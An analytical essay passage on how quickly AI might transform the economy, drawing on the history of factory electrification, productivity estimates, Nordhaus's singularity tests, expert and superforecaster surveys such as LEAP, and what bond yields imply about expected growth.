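The main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1990. He returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000). Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but didn't pass half until around 1919.

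David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafts, an arrangement called group drive that left the factory's layout unchanged. The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a serviceable plant to make the change, and many waited until the 1920s, when they were investing in new plants anyway.

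Price also affected how quickly electricity spread. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

Electricity's effect on productivity was late and large. Manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital combined had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Higher wages also contributed, by giving employers a strong new reason to use their workers better. War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier.

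David also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after more than half of an industry has adopted it. Suppose a new method halves a factory's costs and spreads along an S-curve. Factories switch fastest when adoption is around 50%. Because the industry's total costs are still falling at that point, a given saving becomes a larger share of them, and productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 59% adoption. At 5% adoption, the yearly productivity gain is about a seventh of its peak.

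By the late 1980s, computers had spread through American business about as far as electricity had spread through American factories by 1900. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that it was too early to be disappointed, and American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. But he warned against using the history of the electric motor to predict how quickly computers would spread, because the path of a new technology depends on private and public decisions that nobody has made yet.

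Electrification was also quick for its time. Devine (1983) calls factories' move from steam to electric power perhaps the fastest and most complete of all changes in energy use. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam did not noticeably raise British productivity until after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. The delay was about forty years for electricity and about twenty-five for the microprocessor. If it shrank again by a similar proportion, AI's gains would arrive about sixteen years after ChatGPT, in the late 2030s. Three cases with debatable starting dates can't support a forecast, but they show that the delay can be shorter than it was for electricity.

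### If AI can do the adapting

In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that AI differs from earlier technologies such as the electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself. It says AI is general enough, and enough like a person, to fit into existing work much as a paralegal does for a lawyer, and that much of its spread has therefore bypassed institutions. One survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospital managers were still considering specialised tools. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

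Such figures depend heavily on the question asked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys covered different doctors and different uses, so neither shows how much medicine has changed.

The AI Futures Project's more important claim is that its forecast doesn't depend on most of the economy adopting AI. It argues that the speed of change depends on the boldest users, chiefly AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own models, so they can adopt AI with almost no delay. Once they have superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining barriers, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

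It also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the twenty years of work on self-driving cars show how inefficiently past AI systems learned from data. Future systems may learn as efficiently as people, or more so.

This is a good answer about learning, but it is less convincing about how quickly AI can be proven safe. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. However fast its software learned, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Putting more cars on the road at once would shorten the wait, but regulators may be reluctant to allow that without the proof.

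The reply is therefore stronger for some barriers than for others. AI that can do most office work could also do much of the work of redesigning workflows, cleaning up a company's data and training its staff. A patient's consent, a safety trial and a vote in parliament are not tasks AI could take over in the same way. Existing equipment is a third obstacle, but factory owners in the 1920s overcame it largely by investing in new plants. A company founded today can likewise organise itself around AI from the start, and its older competitors then have to adapt or lose customers.

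The AI Futures Project is also describing AI that doesn't exist yet. The systems Epoch AI tested this autumn could not do Epoch employees' jobs unaided, so they are unlikely to reorganise an insurance company unaided. The forum post *ai is not normal technology* criticises the other side. It argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

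### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Low estimates of AI's economic effect often start from what AI can already do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil breaks down one such estimate by Daron Acemoglu. About 20% of American work, measured by wages, consists of tasks that language models could affect. Companies would save money by automating 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all work. Acemoglu assumes that automation saves 30% of the labor cost, and labor is about half of the total cost, so the cost of these tasks falls by 15% and their productivity rises by about 18%. An 18% gain on 4.6% of the economy raises overall productivity by about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure of 0.7% over ten years.

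Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a technology that is just a better version of today's language models. But he objects that most of the gains will come from tasks that AI can't do at all yet. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for it, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016 the Harvard Business Review published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or making images, the abilities people associated with AI in 2025.

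AI has since moved from solving competition problems to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, which supports Erdil's view of capabilities. His forecast is less convincing. He estimates a 10% or somewhat higher chance of human-level AI by 2030, based on the computation in a human brain and an upper limit on the computation evolution could have used. This method has the same weaknesses as Cotra's biological anchors, including an enormous range of possible answers.

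Acemoglu's method also can't yield more than a doubling of productivity, whatever numbers go into it, because even if AI did every task and labor became free, the other half of the costs would remain. By comparison, a century of growth at 2% a year multiplies output about sevenfold. The method counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out faster invention, so it can't produce "a century in a decade" or test whether invention will speed up. Erdil's criticism applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for rapid progress in capabilities and dispute only how soon it will change everything else.

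### How rare are transformations of this size?

The outside view favours caution, as Williams argues, because extraordinary changes are rare. Tom Davidson tried to quantify this caution in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors". His method forecasts when AI will be able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person, while ignoring almost everything known about AI. The method uses only the facts that researchers began trying in 1956 and have not succeeded, and a rough estimate of how often people achieve goals this ambitious.

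Each year counts as one attempt, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. If the forecaster would have given the first attempt a chance of 1/*m*, then after *n* failures the next attempt has a chance of 1/(*m* + *n*), because every failure is evidence that the task is hard. The chance of success within the next *N* attempts is

*N* / (*m* + *n* + *N* − 1)

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures. If *m* is 300, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. If *m* is 100, it is 5.6%.

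Measuring attempts by effort changes the result. Suppose that each doubling of the computing power used in the largest training runs counts as an attempt, and that this computing power doubled every two years until 2010 and twice a year afterwards. That makes 59 failures so far and 20 more attempts in the next decade. With *m* at 100, the chance of success doubles to about 11%. Davidson weighed several such versions and reached a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

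Davidson meant these figures as a starting point. Someone who begins at 8% can end up much higher after seeing METR's measurements. The method also covers only the arrival of the AI, so a forecaster who doubts the fourth link would need to lower the estimate further to account for the chance that such AI changes the world slowly.

The outside view also depends on which period of history one uses. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers. On that record, one more general-purpose technology should leave the growth rate roughly where it is. Over thousands of years, however, growth has accelerated. The world economy took something like a thousand years to double when nearly everyone farmed, and it now doubles in about 25.

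The economist Robin Hanson divides this history into growth eras, each far faster than the one before. If eras are measured by how many times output doubles, the next transition could come at any time. It seems thousands of years away if they are measured in years, because farming lasted so long. From the beginnings of farming to 1700, the world's population grew from around 5 million to around 600 million, or about seven doublings, and output grew by roughly as much because most people stayed close to subsistence. World output has doubled about seven times since 1800, although two earlier transitions are too few to establish a rule about when the next will come.

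A feedback loop between population and technology is a plausible explanation for why growth sped up in the past. More people had more ideas, those ideas improved technology, and better technology fed still more people. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do research, the economy could again turn extra output into extra researchers, this time by building chips. In 2020 David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted this history with a curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Taken literally, the curve reaches infinite output around 2047.

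Critics reply that figures for output before about 1700 are mostly guesswork, and that a single jump during the Industrial Revolution could explain the data as well as steady acceleration does. Growth since the 1970s has also been slower than Roodman's curve implies. Long-run history is a good reason not to assume that growth can never rise far above 3% a year, but it doesn't help much in predicting when that might happen.

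### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an acceleration in modern statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines a singularity as a point after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labor.

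Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of the paper's simulations. The amount of labor is fixed, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the pace of innovation never changes.

A simplified version with only one kind of capital shows how slow this can be. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital income to labor income rises with the fifth root of effective capital. If capital starts with a third of all income, a tenfold increase in effective capital raises that share to 44%, and a hundredfold increase to 56%. With labor fixed, output growth equals capital's share of income times the growth rate of effective capital. If effective capital grows 10% a year, ignoring any extra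 machines people buy, output growth rises from 3.3% to 4.4% after 24 years and to 5.6% after 48.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. If a singularity were near, then among other things, capital should be replacing labor easily, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of income should be growing, and information technology should be making up more of that capital. By Hanson's count, the evidence pointed away from a singularity on four of the six tests, including productivity growth, which was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and a forum summary of the 2021 version says he found it would not come before 2100.

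The tests are suited to an acceleration that approaches gradually, as in his model. They are much less useful if AI suddenly becomes able to do work that machines could not do before, because the elasticity would then change. Economists estimate the elasticity from past data, and no past machine could design an experiment, so a century of statistics from before 2015 can't show how easily such a machine would replace a researcher. Passing most of the tests would be strong evidence that an acceleration is approaching, but failing them would be little evidence about AI that has yet to arrive.

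The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows Nordhaus's six indicators over time, with fixed rules for deciding whether each one shows signs of a takeoff and how strong those signs are. The lab warns that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming. Rising capital income, for instance, could also result from weaker unions or higher rents.

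### What the economy shows so far

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

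Software should show the effects early, since programmers adopted AI first. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't keep up. Taken at face value, these figures would follow if coding made up a little over a third of the work of releasing software and the rest took as long as before. Poor code is probably not the whole explanation. He et al. (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

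Experts disagree even about how fast productivity grew across the American economy in 2025. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson expects a new technology to follow a J-curve, in which productivity stagnates or dips while companies spend on training and reorganisation, then rises in a "harvest phase". An Economist article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. It also cited the economist Jason Furman, who estimated that data centres and similar investment, which add to growth whether or not anyone is yet using AI productively, accounted for about nine tenths of the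 country's economic growth in the first half of 2025.

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the think tank CSIS argues that recent gains in output per hour look less like the 1990s boom than like 2009, when companies cut staff in a recession. Hours of work have fallen during the recent gains, whereas in the 1990s rising output drove the gains and hours were growing even before the boom. But we would also expect hours to fall if AI were replacing workers, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a repeat of the 1990s than against an effect from AI.

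Both sides of the larger dispute made predictions for 2026 that are compatible with a quarter of businesses using AI and most of them seeing no effect on profits. When members of the AI Futures Project asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". The AI Futures Project expected use to grow quickly, and *AI 2027* describes junior programmers struggling to find work in 2026. But in that scenario AI takes over AI research during 2027 and transforms the wider economy only afterwards.

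Productivity statistics will take years to show whether AI's contribution to growth is rising steadily or doubling every year. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in 2026 and its contribution rises by 0.1 points a year, it will reach 0.4 points in 2028 and 0.6 in 2030. If its contribution doubles every year instead, it will reach 0.8 points in 2028 and 3.2 in 2030. Ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide the 0.4-point gap in 2028, but the 2.6-point gap in 2030 would be hard to miss.

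The gap between code and finished software may provide evidence sooner. If AI can do the adapting, better models should also take over testing, design and customer support, and software releases should start to catch up with code output within a few generations of models. If customers and institutions are the limit, code output could double again while the number of releases barely rises.

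## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and market prices

For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts when AI will match people. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of it arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

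Since 2016 the largest surveys have come from AI Impacts, a research project that writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences. It got 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, from December 2024. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

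The forecast dates hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts found that they then moved one to five decades earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The median date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2060 to 2047, about the date Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given ten years earlier for an easier milestone.

According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

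### The same question in different words

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when this would be true of every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

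*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. More likely, researchers asked about occupations gave later dates because they had just estimated when several specific jobs, such as surgeon, could be automated, which may have reminded them of the parts that are hard to automate.

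In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some researchers gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, while others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first version tends to produce later dates, although a consistent person would give matching answers to both.

Survey results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 1%, 10% and 70%. The average is 27% but the median is 10%, and a headline could report either as what researchers think. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and found a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by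 2103. The often-quoted date of 2047 comes from the wording that gives the earlier answer.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. AI Impacts defends its extinction results in its *FAQ* by noting that four versions of the question gave medians of 5% to 10%. But all four asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show how much the format affected the answers.

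The choice of respondents can also produce near-unanimity. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, found that 98% of those who took the survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the 250 respondents were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and almost all expected it sooner with AI. Scientists who had signed up for ChatGPT were likely to give that answer. "Sooner" also covers both nine years and one year, so the result shows agreement that AI will speed up discovery but doesn't measure how many respondents expect a century of progress in a decade.

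### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and they could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

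Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
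| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts also came closer on the Mathematical Olympiad, where AI won a gold medal in 2025. They had given it an 8.6% chance of doing so, while the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

If the three benchmark results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 0.13% that all three would occur. But the same general improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of progress, which affected their forecasts on every question about it.

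According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), another study asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

Those probabilities now look low. AI progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points a year before April 2024 and has been 15 points a year since. At the newer pace, six years of progress at the earlier pace (48 points) would take just over three years. If the pace then doubled again, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, it would take about a year and seven months. This calculation relies on an index with no natural unit and on one company, so it can't settle the forecast, but it suggests that threefold compression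 of AI progress is much closer than most of the forecasters thought. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require tenfold compression across science as a whole, not just in AI.

### A monthly panel of experts

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that sends its members new questions every month. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

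At first the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and to use 7% of the country's electricity. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued. These forecasts describe an important technology but not decades of progress in a few years, and they are far more cautious than those of AI company leaders.

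Different kinds of expert gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. So there is little support here for the common idea that economists doubt AI while people in the industry believe in it. But experts within each group disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

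The institute has not published an overall score for the panel. Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% chance (median expert) | Happened in September 2026 |
| AI masters FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts expected it | 94% by September 2026 |
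| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest tasks AI does with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected the Millennium Prize forecasts in August and September 2025, only a year before AI solved one of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 passed the programming forecast for 2026 soon after the survey closed in December 2025, and equalled the median expert's forecast for 2030.

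That jump was less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved those three and two more.

The forecasting error on task length is more informative. The institute told forecasters that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. A rise to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies doubling about every seven months, the rate METR first published as the average since 2019. At the four-month doubling time measured since 2024, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. The median superforecaster gave almost the same number as the median expert, so both groups seem to have relied on the older, slower trend.

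### What the panel expects now

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most forecasts moved by one level or less, though about 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

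In the same survey, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as affordable AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

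The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and their median answer gave a 20% chance that it won't. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s, decades later than many AI forecasters' dates. But superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some measures. They thought AI would do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

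### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. That is one of the panel's most widely quoted results, but many readers, and probably many respondents, misunderstood the question.

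The LEAP survey question asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. The blogger titotal, who also criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, discussed this question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose a panel member gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, so on average she expects 35% to choose it (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%). Because the institute scores answers by squared error, her best answer is also 35%, even though she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%. If the institute penalised the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%.

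One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the simpler question about probability, and others may have done the same, so nobody can tell which question the 23% is an answer to.

The institute corrected the wording in its report but defended asking about the panel. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It added that the report's main findings also rested on other evidence. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking directly for the probability, even if nobody could score the answer.

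Another objection, from a commenter, was that the slow scenario was too ambitious for a minimum and might have led respondents to expect more progress in general. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. In mathematics, AI has now gone beyond it. The scenario describes AI systems in 2030 that rarely solve difficult problems in new ways, but by October 2026 AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems.

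Summaries of the panel's results have drawn other complaints. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog called superforecasters "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting, while its full report was more qualified. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

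### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People who follow AI closely did better. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

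| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

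OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave some forecasters an advantage. Those who answered late could see how fast scores could rise, because o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from 2%. The forecasters were also self-selected, so their success does not show that AI enthusiasts in general forecast well.

Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion a year. But even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year. Even people who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 underestimated how much customers would soon pay for it. They also overestimated public concern, so not all their forecasts were too low.

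### Wrong about AI, right about the economy

Superforecasters built their reputation on political questions, where taking the outside view and expecting little change usually produces accurate forecasts. This approach works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

Benchmark scores are especially misleading because they follow an S-curve even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a model scores 2% and its odds of success grow by the same factor each year. Its scores over the next three years might be 13%, 53% and 89%. Someone who saw the first year's gain of 11 points and expected the same gain every year would predict 24% and 35% for the second and third years. Todd made a similar mistake. He also put too much weight on the chance that progress would return to its slower pace from before 2024. His forecasts for FrontierMath were too low, though higher than those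 of most of the panel.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Most economists in a 2026 survey likewise expected growth to stay near its usual range. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected growth of only about 3% to 4% a year, far below what a century of progress in a decade would seem to require. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

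The good forecasts of growth and jobs are weaker evidence of insight than they seem. American growth has been so steady that someone who knows nothing about AI could forecast it well in most years by predicting the usual rate. Some forecasters may also have correctly predicted small economic effects because they wrongly expected AI to be weak.

Still, AI became much more capable than most of them expected, while growth and employment stayed close to their forecasts. Anyone who thought abilities like today's would quickly transform the economy should have expected larger effects. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that products and institutions take time to change. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, which the economy has not yet had a chance to adopt.

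Revenue is an exception to the pattern, because it measures real use and forecasters still underestimated it. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of American output, and some of that revenue comes from other countries, so sales can double in a year without visibly changing national statistics.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

Even if experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks, their forecasts for 2040 may not deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

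Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. Lifland expects AI to automate research within a few years. Ege Erdil, who wrote Epoch AI's critique of Acemoglu, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI notes that they disagree mainly about what benchmarks show, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right.

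A result should change how much we trust two groups of forecasters only in proportion to how differently they predicted it. In the tournament, the experts gave the MMLU result a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave it 7.2%, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on language models should now favour the experts by about 78% to 22%. The other two benchmarks add less evidence than they seem to, because the same mistake explains the forecasting errors on all three. The ratio is not evidence about whether factories or hospitals can change quickly, since neither group's forecast of an exam score depended on that.

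Repeated errors in one direction are a better reason to revise long-term forecasts. Anyone who expects to move their forecast earlier next year should move it earlier now. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier. They then forecast a date for a famous mathematical breakthrough that was about 28 years too late. LEAP's members have forecast too low on most of the capability questions in the table above. Anyone who uses these groups' dates should probably shift them earlier, though nobody can say by how much. Their forecasts of economic growth don't need the same correction, because they have not been too low so far.

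### What interest rates imply

Prediction markets offer forecasts from people who lose money when they are wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that these markets put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than LEAP's experts do. But the markets are small and depend on exact definitions. Betting on a distant date also ties up money for years, which makes those prices less reliable than prices for an election next month.

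The bond market is far larger. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that it should react strongly if investors expected AI to cause a growth explosion. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

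*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is how much people prefer to have things sooner, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

A high risk of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people who may not survive have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore expected both very good and very bad AI to raise real rates. They also found that rates have tended to be higher when people expected more growth. Long-term rates were low when they wrote, which they took as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

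The test is less sensitive than it first appears. Take a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years. Suppose the real interest rate is normally 2%, but that a growth explosion would raise it to 20% from the eleventh year on. These rates are invented. The yield on the bond then depends on the chance investors give to the explosion:

| Chance of a growth explosion in ten years | Thirty-year real yield |
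|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 8.9% |

An explosion would make the bond nearly worthless, so a 10% chance of one lowers the bond's price by about 10%. Spread over thirty years, that drop raises the annual yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

The yield on American thirty-year inflation-protected bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to a little over 2.5% in late 2025. In this example, a 25% to 30% chance of a growth explosion could produce a rise of that size. So could large government deficits or the end of central banks' bond purchases, with no contribution from AI. It is hard to believe that investors are nearly certain of a growth explosion when yields are at this level, but they could still see a substantial minority chance of one.

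Even that reading assumes that bond prices reflect what well-informed people believe about AI. An investor who expects an explosion can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to agree, even if the explosion hasn't happened yet. But if they take ten years to agree, the investor may run out of money first. Most bond traders also have little expertise in AI, and the experts on LEAP's panel failed to predict much of what happened within a year.

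The equation represents everyone as one person with one income, which matters if AI makes the economy richer but many workers poorer. People who expect to lose their wages should save more now, and their saving would push interest rates down. Owners of AI companies would have reason to save less, so the overall effect on rates depends on how much each group saves.

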